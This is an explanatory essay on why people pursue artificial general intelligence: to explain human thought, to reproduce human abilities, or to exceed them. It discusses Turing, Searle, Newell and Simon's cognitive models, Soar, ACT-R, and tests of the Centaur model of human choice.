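# What Artificial General Intelligence Is For: Studying Minds, Copying Human Abilities or Exceeding Them

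## Three purposes and how to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can handle about the full range of intellectual problems that humans handle. Most AI programs have been far narrower. A program that plays chess, for example, cannot look for cancer in X-ray images. People who want to build AGI give three main reasons: it would help explain how minds work, reproduce what humans can do, or do what humans cannot. These purposes call for different machines, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another.

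AI researchers were pursuing general intelligence decades before the term "artificial general intelligence" became popular. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that machines would one day handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, reads this as an early definition of general intelligence. He says that by the end of the 1960s most researchers had turned to specific problems, and later to specific problems with economic value. The term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who disliked that narrowing. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it as an attempt to return to the original goal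 after projects such as Deep Blue, the chess system that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, thought the term implied that colleagues who built game-playing programs were wasting their time, though their work later helped the whole field.

There is no generally accepted definition of AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) take this disagreement as a sign of conflicting values. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic output, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Roitblat requires the full range of human problem solving, but the machine need not solve each problem as a person would. Whether AGI already exists depends partly on the definition. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, report that Chen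 and colleagues judge today's language models (programs that learn from huge bodies of text) by performance alone and conclude in *Nature* that they already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. Roitblat also considers everything that people still do for the models, from choosing the problems to designing the training, and thinks they are nowhere near general intelligence.

### Human-like, human-level and superintelligent

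A system is human-level if it performs about as well as humans, by whatever process. It is human-like if its processes or behaviour resemble a human's, however well it performs. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call the two properties logically independent, meaning that a system can have either without the other. Roitblat describes the most successful chess programs as working through a branching tree of possible moves and countermoves. Deep Blue played at least as well as the best humans, but its search was far larger than any person could carry out.

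The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) illustrates the reverse case with a sum in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In an imagined question-and-answer session, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. People make this mistake when they forget to carry a one from the tens column into the hundreds. A program that always added slowly and dropped carries would be human-like, but anyone careful with a pencil would outperform it.

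Likeness can also mean more than one thing. Subasioglu and Subasioglu mean likeness of process. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, define it by behaviour: a human-like system makes judgments similar in quality to people's, with similar errors, uncertainty and spread of answers across a population. They borrow three levels of description from the vision theorist David Marr. We can describe any information-processing system by the problem it solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, or the physical parts that carry out those steps. A machine may resemble a person at one level and differ at the others. The adding program might give an answer that is 100 too low because its procedure loses track of a carry, as a person's does, or because a programmer told it to subtract 100 from one answer in ten.

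Many standard tests of AI do not measure how closely a system resembles people. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks (sets of problems with fixed official answers) on topics such as irony, moral judgment and social support, and gave them to a pool of 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A system with a perfect score on that test would often disagree with the people it was meant to resemble. Ying and colleagues chose topics that call for subjective judgment, so the figures do not apply to arithmetic or chess, where there is a right answer or a winner.

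A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It would need great breadth as well as great ability, so Deep Blue, which could only play chess, does not qualify. It would not have to be human-like in any respect. The Oxford Martin School (2014) described the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a study of humanity's future if machine brains surpass general human intelligence.

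### Three early statements

Newell and Simon wanted to explain thought by building it. In the subtitle of *GPS* (1961), they described the General Problem Solver as a program that "simulates human thought". It was a cognitive model, a program offered as an account of how people perform some mental task. According to *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024), Newell and Simon described the empirical research of AI in a 1976 lecture as understanding human intelligence by replicating it.

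Turing supplied a standard of success for reproducing human abilities. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman he cannot see and tries to work out which is which. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Typing keeps physical abilities out of the contest, and Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. He granted that a machine might think quite unlike a person and fail the game for that reason, but answered that this would not matter if a machine could play well. The game tests whether someone has copied human intellectual behaviour but gives no reason for wanting the copy. A replica is a system built to reproduce human intelligence as a whole, in behaviour or in process.

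In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1966) wanted a machine that would do more than people can. He opened by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, including the designing of machines. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this definition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

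### A tool for studying the mind, or a mind

Newell and Simon's work leaves open whether a program that simulates thinking also thinks. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished two answers. According to the view he called weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program is a mind that literally understands things, and its program is itself the explanation of how people understand them.

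Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although this isn't in the story. The program could give the same answer because it held a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. A supporter of weak AI can draw from this the hypothesis that people store knowledge of restaurants in a similar form. A supporter of strong AI also believes that the machine understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

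Searle had no objection to weak AI, at least in that article. He argued against strong AI with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on the symbols' shapes. With good enough rules, his answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he would still not understand a word. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program can never be sufficient for understanding. Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would understand no more than before.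 His critics can still say that the man's head now contains a second system, which understands what the man does not. Searle finds that absurd, and much of his case depends on the reader agreeing.

The dispute matters to anyone who hopes that the finished machine will itself be the explanation of the mind, or who wants a fellow mind for its own sake. It matters less to a psychologist who wants a cognitive model, because weak AI is enough for that and the Chinese room argument does not apply to it. Someone who wants labour or medical discoveries from a machine can ignore the question of understanding if the results are good. Searle's strong AI is also different from AGI, although Dietrich and colleagues, for instance, use "strong AI" for the general goal of replicating human-like intelligence. Searle's definition requires understanding rather than general ability, so it would include a program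 that truly understood restaurant stories and could do nothing else, but exclude a machine that solved every problem humans can solve without understanding any of them.

### Four reasons for building human-level AI

Dietrich and colleagues ask why anyone should want human-level AI, and suggest four kinds of reason. One is company, since we would have created our equals and would no longer be alone in the universe. They call this reason mythopoetic and link it to the long tradition of stories about artificial humans. Another is curiosity, which they illustrate with George Mallory's reason for wanting to climb Everest, "Because it is there." The scientific reason is that we would learn a lot about how we come to be smart by building a machine as smart as we are. The economic reason is that machines could do work too dangerous, expensive or unpleasant for people. They regard the influence of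 curiosity, science and economics on AI research as well documented, but only suspect that the wish for company has had a subtler effect.

The scientific reason is the same as the purpose of explaining minds. The economic reason belongs with reproducing what humans can do. It requires only human-level performance, since employers have no use for a machine that copies human mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. The wish for company also belongs there, but it requires something closer to a replica, because a machine with nothing like a human psychology would hardly count as an equal. Curiosity can lead someone to pursue any of the three purposes, with no stated benefit beyond the attempt. Exceeding humans is not on the list, which is natural because the list is of reasons to build AI at the human level.

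Dietrich and colleagues reject all four reasons. They think the scientific one has the order backwards, because nobody can replicate an extraordinarily complex system without first knowing how it works. Their other objections are moral. A machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death. Builders moved by curiosity would be risking the machine's life rather than their own, and Dietrich and colleagues compare them to people who have a baby because they are bored. A machine made for company might end up as an exhibit or a pet, and one made to work would be a slave.

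These moral objections apply only to machines with a human-like psychology, so how widely they apply depends on whether human-level ability requires such a psychology. Dietrich and colleagues suppose that a machine with human-like intelligence would at least register stress, including stress about imagined future events, but they concede that nobody knows how human-like the psychology of a general intelligence has to be. Their own proposal comes closer to the purpose of exceeding humans. They argue that AI should compensate for what people do badly, so that people and machines together can solve problems neither could solve alone.

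### Four questions to ask of each purpose

Each purpose is an argument for building something, and we can break each argument into its parts by asking the same four questions. What would someone have to build? What is the benefit? How would building it produce that benefit? Would something less produce it too?

The three purposes call for different machines even when the task is a single sum. A psychologist who wants to explain mental arithmetic needs a program that fails to carry a digit for the same reason people do. A machine playing Turing's game needs to pause for 30 seconds and give a wrong total, whatever the cause, because an instant, correct answer would reveal that it is a machine. An engineer who wants correct sums removes both the error and the pause. Ying and colleagues draw a similar distinction among harder tasks. They write that reproducing human errors may do harm in proving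 theorems or predicting protein structures. Questions of humour or moral permissibility, however, have no single right answer, so they think a test of human-likeness should compare a system's answers to these questions with the judgments of actual people.

The three purposes also benefit different people in different ways. Studying minds can give scientists knowledge, copying human abilities can give employers labour, and exceeding those abilities can give patients treatments that no doctor had found. Human-likeness can also be useful outside the laboratory. Ying and colleagues suggest that people would work more easily with a machine whose actions they can predict, and that researchers could try out a study on simulated participants before recruiting real ones.

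It is easy to overlook that a machine can be built without delivering its intended benefit. Roitblat points out that a system's success at solving a problem does not show how it solved it. Inferring the method from the success is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. A machine could therefore match people on every test and still explain nothing about them until someone showed that it worked as they do. This does not matter for a purpose that needs only results, but such a purpose depends on other conditions. Good, for instance, said that his ultraintelligent machine would bring its benefits only if it was docile.

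A case for AGI, rather than for AI of some kind, has to name a benefit that capable people could not get from a collection of narrow programs. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, has no general intelligence, yet it clearly outperforms teams of humans at that task, as Dietrich and colleagues note. A cognitive model of how people add or understand stories need only cover that one ability. Roitblat's account of the field suggests that one benefit of AGI could be formulating problems. Many real problems have no agreed goal and no fixed set of moves, and people now do the hard work of turning them into problems that a program can solve. Narrow programs would leave that work to people, however many programs there were.

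## Writing programs to explain human thought

In the 1950s Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw began writing programs that modeled human thinking and comparing them with how people solved problems. They argued that a program explains how a person solves a problem if it solves the problem in the same way. Their argument depends only on what Searle called weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

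Newell, Shaw and Simon first had to decide what would count as an explanation. They found no satisfactory statement in the literature on problem solving, so they wrote their own. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they asked for a theory that predicts how a person will perform on particular tasks, and that identifies the processes behind the performance and the mechanisms that carry them out. Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, later compared this to explaining a magic trick. A spectator may predict that a rabbit will come out of the hat, but she can't explain the trick until she knows how the rabbit got there.

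### Thinking aloud

Simon and Newell describe the research as a series of steps. Researchers choose a kind of problem that people find hard and write a program that solves it, using processes like the human ones as far as the evidence allows. They leave out anything people cannot do, such as very rapid arithmetic. Next they collect detailed data on people solving the same problems, compare the program with the people, and change it to match them more closely. They then repeat the work on other tasks, using the same elementary processes each time.

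Researchers can get detailed data by giving someone a problem, asking her to think aloud as she works on it, and writing down what she says. Psychologists call this record a protocol. The program produces a comparable record, called a trace, which lists its steps in order. Comparing the trace with the protocol checks the program at every step the person mentioned, not just at the final answer. Newell and Simon report in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that many of the basic mechanisms of their General Problem Solver (GPS) came from careful analysis of such protocols.

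GPS worked mainly by means-ends analysis. The program compared its current situation with the goal, found a difference, and picked an operator (an allowed move) that reduced differences of that kind. If it could not usefully apply the operator yet, it set a subgoal of changing the situation until it could.

In a simplified example of the logic tasks GPS worked on, the program starts with the statement "The road is open, and if the bus is not running then the train is" and must derive "The train is running or the bus is." It is allowed three moves. It may swap the two sides of an "and" or an "or". It may keep the left side of an "and" and drop the right. It may also replace "if not A, then B" with "A or B".

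| Current statement | Difference from the goal | Move |
|---|---|---|
| The road is open, and if the bus is not running then the train is. | It mentions the road. | Dropping the right side would lose the wrong half, so the subgoal is to get the useful half onto the left. Swap the sides. |
| If the bus is not running then the train is, and the road is open. | It still mentions the road. | Drop the right side. |
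| If the bus is not running then the train is. | It has "if" where the goal has "or". | Replace "if not A, then B" with "A or B". |
| The bus is running or the train is. | The order is wrong. | Swap the sides. |
| The train is running or the bus is. | None. | Stop. |

If a person working on this problem says first that she has to get rid of the road, and then that the part she wants is on the wrong side, her protocol matches the first two rows. Another person might reach the same answer by rewriting the "if" first and dealing with the road later, and the program would be wrong about how he got there. The researcher could revise the program to deal with differences between "if" and "or" first, but would then need to try it on new problems, because anyone can adjust a program until it fits one record of one person.

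An earlier program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in logic before anyone made this comparison. Simon and Newell estimate that finding its proofs by brute force would have meant examining so many possibilities that the number would have hundreds or thousands of digits. For the harder proofs, the Logic Theorist typically searched a tree of about 50 branches, using rules of thumb to choose where to look. Simon and Newell thought people also solved hard problems by searching selectively rather than quickly.

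The program showed that a few simple abilities, such as storing and comparing patterns, are enough for a task that requires thinking when people do it. Simon and Newell called this only a first step, and admitted that there was only slender evidence that the program worked the way people do. One similarity was that its ability to solve a problem depended on which problems it had been given before, as it does with people. But there were also important differences between its processes and human ones.

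Writing a theory as a program also forces its author to spell out what she means by a word like "memory", though the theory may still be false. Psychologists of the time distrusted explanations that referred to vague things inside the head, and Simon and Newell replied that a program containing a magical instruction will not run.

### Programs as experiments

Newell and Simon gave a broader justification for this way of working in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published the following year. They argued that computer science is an empirical science and that every new program is an experiment, because researchers don't know how it will behave until they run it. A few runs are often enough because, unlike most things scientists study, a program can be inspected to see why it behaved as it did. Researchers don't need to build a hundred copies of a theorem prover, for example, to find out that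 it has too many possibilities to search.

They granted that people also build programs for economic reasons, but complained that society often takes these to be the only reasons. As basic scientists, they built programs to discover new phenomena and to analyse known ones.

Their main example of a discovery was the physical symbol system hypothesis. Such a system is, roughly, a machine that can hold, create, copy, change and destroy patterns that can stand for things. The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, by which they meant action of about the same scope as a human's. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which gave doctors a kind of cause to look for before anyone had identified the germ behind a particular illness.

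AI researchers test the hypothesis's claim that a symbol system is sufficient for intelligence by trying to build one that acts intelligently. Psychologists test its claim that a symbol system is necessary by asking whether human intelligence, the best-known example, comes from one too. A cognitive model of a person working on a logic problem was therefore also evidence about what any intelligent thing must be like.

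This hypothesis is much harder to test than the claim that GPS solves a logic problem as a certain person does. A mismatch between the program's trace and the person's protocol could refute that claim. The hypothesis is that a large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, so when one program fails, a supporter can always say that somebody should have organised it differently. Newell and Simon also counted the lack of an equally specific rival theory as evidence for their hypothesis. That was reasonable in 1975, but it depended on which rivals existed, and Dietrich and colleagues describe how the field turned in the 1980s to artificial neural networks, which do not start from symbols.

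### Newell's case for one program that does many tasks

So far the argument supports cognitive models, but not AGI. Newell gave a reason to want more generality when he commented on a set of papers at a psychology symposium. He admired the papers and said that half of him was delighted with the field, but the other half was distressed because he could not see how the results would ever fit together.

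Newell (1972), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were using to explain them, such as whether the mind works on several things at once or one at a time. He compared this to a game of twenty questions, in which each answer should narrow down the possibilities, but in psychology the questions never seemed to get answered. He doubted that another thirty years of this work, and another hundred phenomena, would produce a science of human behaviour.

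One of Newell's examples was an experiment in which people hear two series of items at once, one in each ear. They find it easier to report everything from the left ear and then everything from the right than to report the items in pairs. An early explanation was that switching between ears takes time. After hundreds of papers on the subject, a new one proposed that items fade from memory, and that the order of reporting matters only because it determines how long each item must be remembered. Newell did not judge which explanation was right, but he was confident that the new paper would not settle the question.

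Newell thought the trouble had two causes. People can do the same task by quite different methods, depending on their goals and on small details of the task. Psychologists' theories also covered only some of the mind's machinery. A theory might describe a short-term and a long-term memory but leave out the control structure, which determines what the mind does next. Newell compared this to knowing that a programming language can add, multiply and take logarithms, but not knowing which sequences of those operations are possible. Without a control structure to limit the possible methods, a psychologist can invent a new one for each task, and whenever an experiment contradicts her theory, she can say that people must have used some other method.

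Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that actually carry out the experimental task. They could study one complicated task, such as chess, until they understood all of it. Or they could keep their many small experiments and build a single system that takes in the instructions for each one and performs it. A variation of the third remedy was to write one program that could take a standard intelligence test.

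Newell gave Donald Dansereau's work on mental multiplication as a partial example of the second remedy. It shows how such work limits a theorist's freedom to adjust a model to fit the data. Dansereau wanted to explain how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads. His model had at least half a dozen parameters, such as the time it takes to move a number into memory. He measured them in a series of small, separate experiments and used those values in the model, rather than adjusting them until the model's times matched people's.

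The third remedy constrains theories further by requiring a single system to model many tasks. If psychologists have separate models of ten tasks, each with six adjustable numbers, they can adjust 60 numbers to fit the data. A single system with six adjustable numbers has to fit all ten tasks with the same six values, and a change that improves its fit on multiplication may ruin its fit on a memory test. Theories that fit one task equally well will therefore probably not all fit ten.

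This is the best scientific reason for wanting a general system rather than a collection of narrow ones, but it leaves open how general the system has to be. Newell's own examples were a set of laboratory tasks and an intelligence test, which cover far less than the full range of human problems. Each added task provides another check, whether or not the system has become an AGI. A psychologist could stop at 50 tasks and still have most of what Newell wanted.

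### Soar and ACT-R

Newell spent much of his later career on the third remedy. The National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) describe him as increasingly concerned with the limitations that kept his early programs from growing into a wholly general theory. This concern led to Soar, which he presented as a unified theory of cognition. In the symposium paper, he had picked 1992 as the date by which psychologists might know whether their game of twenty questions had worked. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he worked on Soar until his death in 1992.

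Soar is a cognitive architecture, one fixed set of mechanisms meant to underlie all of a person's mental tasks. Its control structure is a production system, a set of rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". Newell had written for the symposium that a production system was the only model of human control processes he knew of. When Soar's rules don't settle what to do next, it sets up a subgoal of resolving the impasse. Once it succeeds, it can store the result as a new rule and avoid the same impasse later. In the example about the bus, a beginner has to work out how to get the useful half of the statement onto the left. After practice, she just swaps the sides. Soar uses the same mechanism to explain both the effort and the improvement, whatever the task.

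ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson, also uses production rules, but it has a separate memory for facts and makes numerical predictions about how long it takes to recall them. Each fact has a level of activation, which depends on how often and how recently the person has used it. If she used it t₁ seconds ago, and before that t₂ seconds ago, and so on, its basic activation is

A = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

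and the time needed to recall it is proportional to e^−A. For a fact she has used only once, this makes recall time proportional to the square root of the time since she used it. A fact from 400 seconds ago should take twice as long to recall as one from 100 seconds ago, if we ignore the effects of context and random variation. A theorist can't change the equation for each experiment without giving up the claim that people have one memory for facts. The same equation has to work for multiplication tables and for the names of new colleagues.

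Researchers have also tested the general plan of such systems against brain scans. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom drew on Soar and ACT-R to propose a Common Model of Cognition, an attempt at a consensus on the structures and processes that a human-like mind needs. Rosenbloom and Forbus (2019), in *Expanding and Repositioning Cognitive Science*, report that Stocco and colleagues used it to model how regions of the brain are functionally connected, and that it did better than traditional approaches when compared with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data. This summary is not neutral, because Rosenbloom helped to propose the model. The result supports the model's broad division of the mind into parts, but is little evidence about whether people follow the particular rules in any one program.

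An architecture still leaves the theorist some freedom. To model multiplication in ACT-R, a researcher usually has to write rules for multiplying, and several different sets of rules may give the right answers. Newell anticipated this problem and compared it to working out a computer's machine language from the outputs of its programs, without seeing any code. Almost any method will run on almost any control structure, but each structure has its own pattern of delays and memory loads. He thought researchers could use these patterns to identify the right structure if they studied a large and varied set of tasks.

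Dietrich and colleagues list Soar and ACT-R among the projects that set out to replicate at least some aspects of human-level intelligence, and say that all attempts to build human-like AI have so far failed. This is a fair criticism of projects that aim to build a complete artificial person, but it matters less for Newell's purpose, because a system that covers only part of human thought can still rule out theories of that part.

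### Same behaviour, different processes

Two programs can produce the same behavior through different processes. Simon and Newell accepted this from the start, and wrote that a program explains human problem solving only to the extent that its processes match those people use. Think-aloud protocols help test this, but people don't mention everything they do, and two different programs may both match every step people report.

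Newell's answer was that different methods take different amounts of time and memory. Suppose one program adds 8 and 5 by recalling the answer and another counts up from 8. Both output 13, but the counting program takes longer on 8 + 5 than on 8 + 2, while the recalling program may take the same time on both. A psychologist can therefore find out which program is more like a person by timing people on many sums. If some people count and others recall, their average times may look like those of a third method that nobody used, so Newell's rule was "Never average over methods".

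Errors and delays are also useful because they show the mind's limits. Simon and Newell point out that when people are good at a task, their behaviour mostly reflects what the task requires. Everyone who adds correctly gets the same total, for example, so we can't learn how people think from their totals. From experiments that push people to their limits, Simon and Newell estimated that people can hold about seven symbols in short-term memory and need 5 or 10 seconds to store a new one in long-term memory.

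Rosenbloom and Forbus think that a theory of how to do a task should let a machine do the task. Their example of a formula that falls short is Fitts' law, which uses an object's size and distance to predict accurately how long a person takes to move a pointer to it, but can't move a pointer. By this standard, a good cognitive model has to solve the problem as well as match a person's timing and mistakes.

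Even then, some of the likeness between a program and a person may come from the words we use to describe them. West and Travis (1991), in *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*, observe that we use the word "memory" for both computers and minds and define it similarly in each case. That is a good reason to trust measured delays and errors more than the labels in a diagram. The shared vocabulary doesn't undermine the method, because calling part of a program "memory" doesn't make it forget at the same rate as a person.

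Even so, there may always be another program that matches all the data so far. Scientists in other fields have the same problem, and they usually look for a new case where competing theories predict different results, rather than conclude that their theories explain nothing.

### Understanding a finished copy

Even if the method succeeded completely and someone built a program that matched a person on every task, we might understand neither the program nor the person.

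The natural reply is Newell and Simon's point that we can open a program and look inside. A researcher could delete a rule and give the program the same problem again with everything else unchanged. She can't do that with a person, who will at least remember the problem from last time. Newell and Simon also started with small programs and reused the same elementary processes in larger ones, so researchers who work this way may already understand most of the parts of the final program.

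A program with a million rules could be open to inspection but too big for anyone to follow. Simon and Newell also admitted that programming languages are as much a barrier to outsiders as mathematics is in physics. The reply works better for programs that people wrote rule by rule than for large neural models, whose inner workings come from training.

### Whether the explanation has to come first

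Dietrich and colleagues think we must know how a mind works before we can replicate it. They admit that people can sometimes build things they don't understand. Someone can light a fire without knowing any chemistry, for example, as long as they know that sticks burn and rocks don't. But Dietrich and colleagues think a mind is far too complicated for anyone to build one by chance and then take it apart to learn how human minds work.

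Dietrich and colleagues consider a possible counterexample, developmental robotics, in which researchers build robots that learn in stages like those of a child. They reply that the researchers largely understood those stages already, from work with humans and other animals, and put that knowledge into the robot. They argue that "emulation is not explanation" and add that we learn nothing about how people think from AlphaFold's success.

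This is a strong objection to building a mind first and studying it later, but Newell and Simon didn't do that. Their programs began as guesses based on what people said while solving problems. When a program's trace didn't match the protocol, they learned that the guess was wrong and changed it. Knowledge about people went into the programs, as Dietrich and colleagues say it must, but testing the programs also added to that knowledge. Newell and Simon didn't have to understand the whole mind before writing the first program, because they could learn from testing a wrong theory.

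Dietrich and colleagues partly blame behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only outward behaviour, for the mistake of treating emulation as explanation. For a behaviourist, once a machine did the right things, there would be nothing more to explain. Some early researchers may have held this view, but Simon and Newell wrote that matching a person's behaviour does not explain the process behind it. If emulation means getting the same results, they would have agreed that it is not explanation.

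### Whether the science needs a replica

Hayes and Ford argue in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that trying to build a replica of a human is not sensible, even if the main goal is to understand human intelligence. They think cognitive science should look for general principles that apply to any thinking thing, much as aerodynamics applies to both birds and aeroplanes. Dogs, for example, can think but would not do well at Turing's game. Hayes and Ford suspect that the most fundamental parts of human thought are not distinctively human, and that we can't understand human thought until we firmly grasp the basic principles.

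They also think imitation is a poor guide to research. A player who seems wrong in 10% of what he says will almost always lose Turing's game, so the game can't measure partial progress. It also rewards tricks. The winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on the game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. This looks like a human error but has nothing to do with why people make typing errors.

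Most of this is compatible with Newell's argument. He wanted a system that performs many tasks by human processes, which is very different from a machine that can pass for a person in conversation. We might learn from general principles that any thinker with limited memory will sometimes lose track of a carry, but to explain why people can hold about seven symbols rather than 20, we need a model of people in particular. Rosenbloom and Forbus want cognitive science to study both the general principles and people, as part of a larger effort to understand intelligence in humans, animals and machines.

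Researchers disagree about whether they should have to fit their work into one overall system. Hayes and Ford say this is an unreasonable constraint on a science, and that someone studying vision should be free to ignore the rest of the mind. Newell thought psychology's findings were not building into a coherent whole because it lacked such a constraint. The answer may depend on the subject. Newell's argument relies on people being able to do a task in several ways, as they can when multiplying 17 by 638. Nobody chooses how to detect the edge of a table, so a program that only detects edges may still teach us a lot about how people see.

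## What current AI models reveal about human minds

Newell and Simon wrote their programs as guesses about how people think. Companies design today's language models to be useful rather than to explain how people think. But these models will attempt almost any task that someone can describe in words, a far wider range than Soar or ACT-R covered, so some psychologists have tried to use them as research tools.

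One of the most ambitious attempts to study human minds with AI is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and a large team trained on records of psychology experiments. Binz told BBC Science Focus that his institute's ultimate goal is to understand human cognition, and that one way to do this is to build models that reproduce whatever is going on in the mind (*This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*). Centaur predicts people's choices well, but psychologists disagree about how much anyone can learn from that.

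### Turning experiments into text

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They then assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning to categorize things, planning and other subjects.

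The team rewrote every session in plain English. One record might begin with instructions to choose between two slot machines, B and C, and then describe how the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got nothing. The team trained the model to predict each choice from everything earlier in the session. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and adjusted only a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

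To test Centaur, the team held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. If a model gave probability p to the choice a person made, it scored −ln p for that choice, and the team averaged these scores over all the choices. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the person's choice a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that always gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, and 14 existing models from psychology and statistics, most of them made for one kind of task, averaged 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% to the person's choice, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

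The team then tried Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logic problems) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new story changed the setting of the two-step task. In the standard version, a participant picks one of two spaceships, which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to another, and then asks one of two aliens there for treasure. In the new version, the participant travelled by magic carpet under the same rules. The new number of options was three slot machines, because Psych-101 had games with two and with more than three, but none with three. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because people's choices are harder to predict in some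 tasks than in others. Binz and colleagues also tried six more kinds of experiment, and Centaur predicted people better than Llama in all of them, though in one the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told The New York Times (2025) that this was the first model able to do all these types of task just as a human subject would.

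### Where Centaur's lead comes from

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameter values to everybody in the training data. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, so that a cautious gambler and a reckless one get different values. Centaur reads everything the participant has done so far in the session, and may be able to infer from this how cautious she is.

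In two experiments, Binz and colleagues estimated a ceiling, the best score a model could get if each choice depended only on the options in front of the person. Centaur beat this ceiling because it could also use patterns in the person's earlier choices. When the team made it predict each choice separately, it did only about as well as the specialised models and reached roughly half of the estimated ceiling. At least in those two experiments, Centaur's lead over the specialised models seems to have come from using the person's earlier choices.

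Researchers at Zhejiang University tested the same suspicion in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025). They took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and removed information that a participant would need. One version had no instructions, another kept only the keys the person had pressed, as a string of letters, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the string of letters.

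The researchers conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their best evidence is the string of letters, because nobody could tell from it what the task was. But some of these cues reflect how people behave. Someone who has pressed the same key six times may well press it again, and a good theory of her behaviour should cover that. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three versions than with the original text, so it was using information in the original wording, though that text may have helped partly because it resembled the training data.

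Centaur did not obey the instruction to answer J, as a real participant would have. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text after the instruction showed a participant who pressed other keys as well. A sensible observer who saw her ignore the instruction 20 times would expect her to ignore it again. A fairer test would let the model make all the choices itself.

### Predicting one choice and playing a whole game

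Namazova and colleagues ran tests of this kind, starting from the premise that a model can predict a person's next choice very well and still behave nothing like a person when it makes choices on its own. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds with two slot machines. The left one pays out more often for the first 50 rounds and the right one does after that, and she switches from left to right at round 55. A model that always expects her to repeat her last choice will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. If the same model plays the game itself, it will pick one machine and never switch.

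Centaur played three games in which its own choices went into the record in place of a person's. The first was like the game above. Centaur predicted choices in it better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly after the machines changed over, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's play was more lifelike. Both were compared with the simple learning model that had generated the data, so this game did not compare Centaur directly with people.

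In the second game, the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one choice left or six. People try the less familiar machine more often when they have six, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect, although its training data included the horizon task. Unlike people's, its choices also did not improve over the six rounds.

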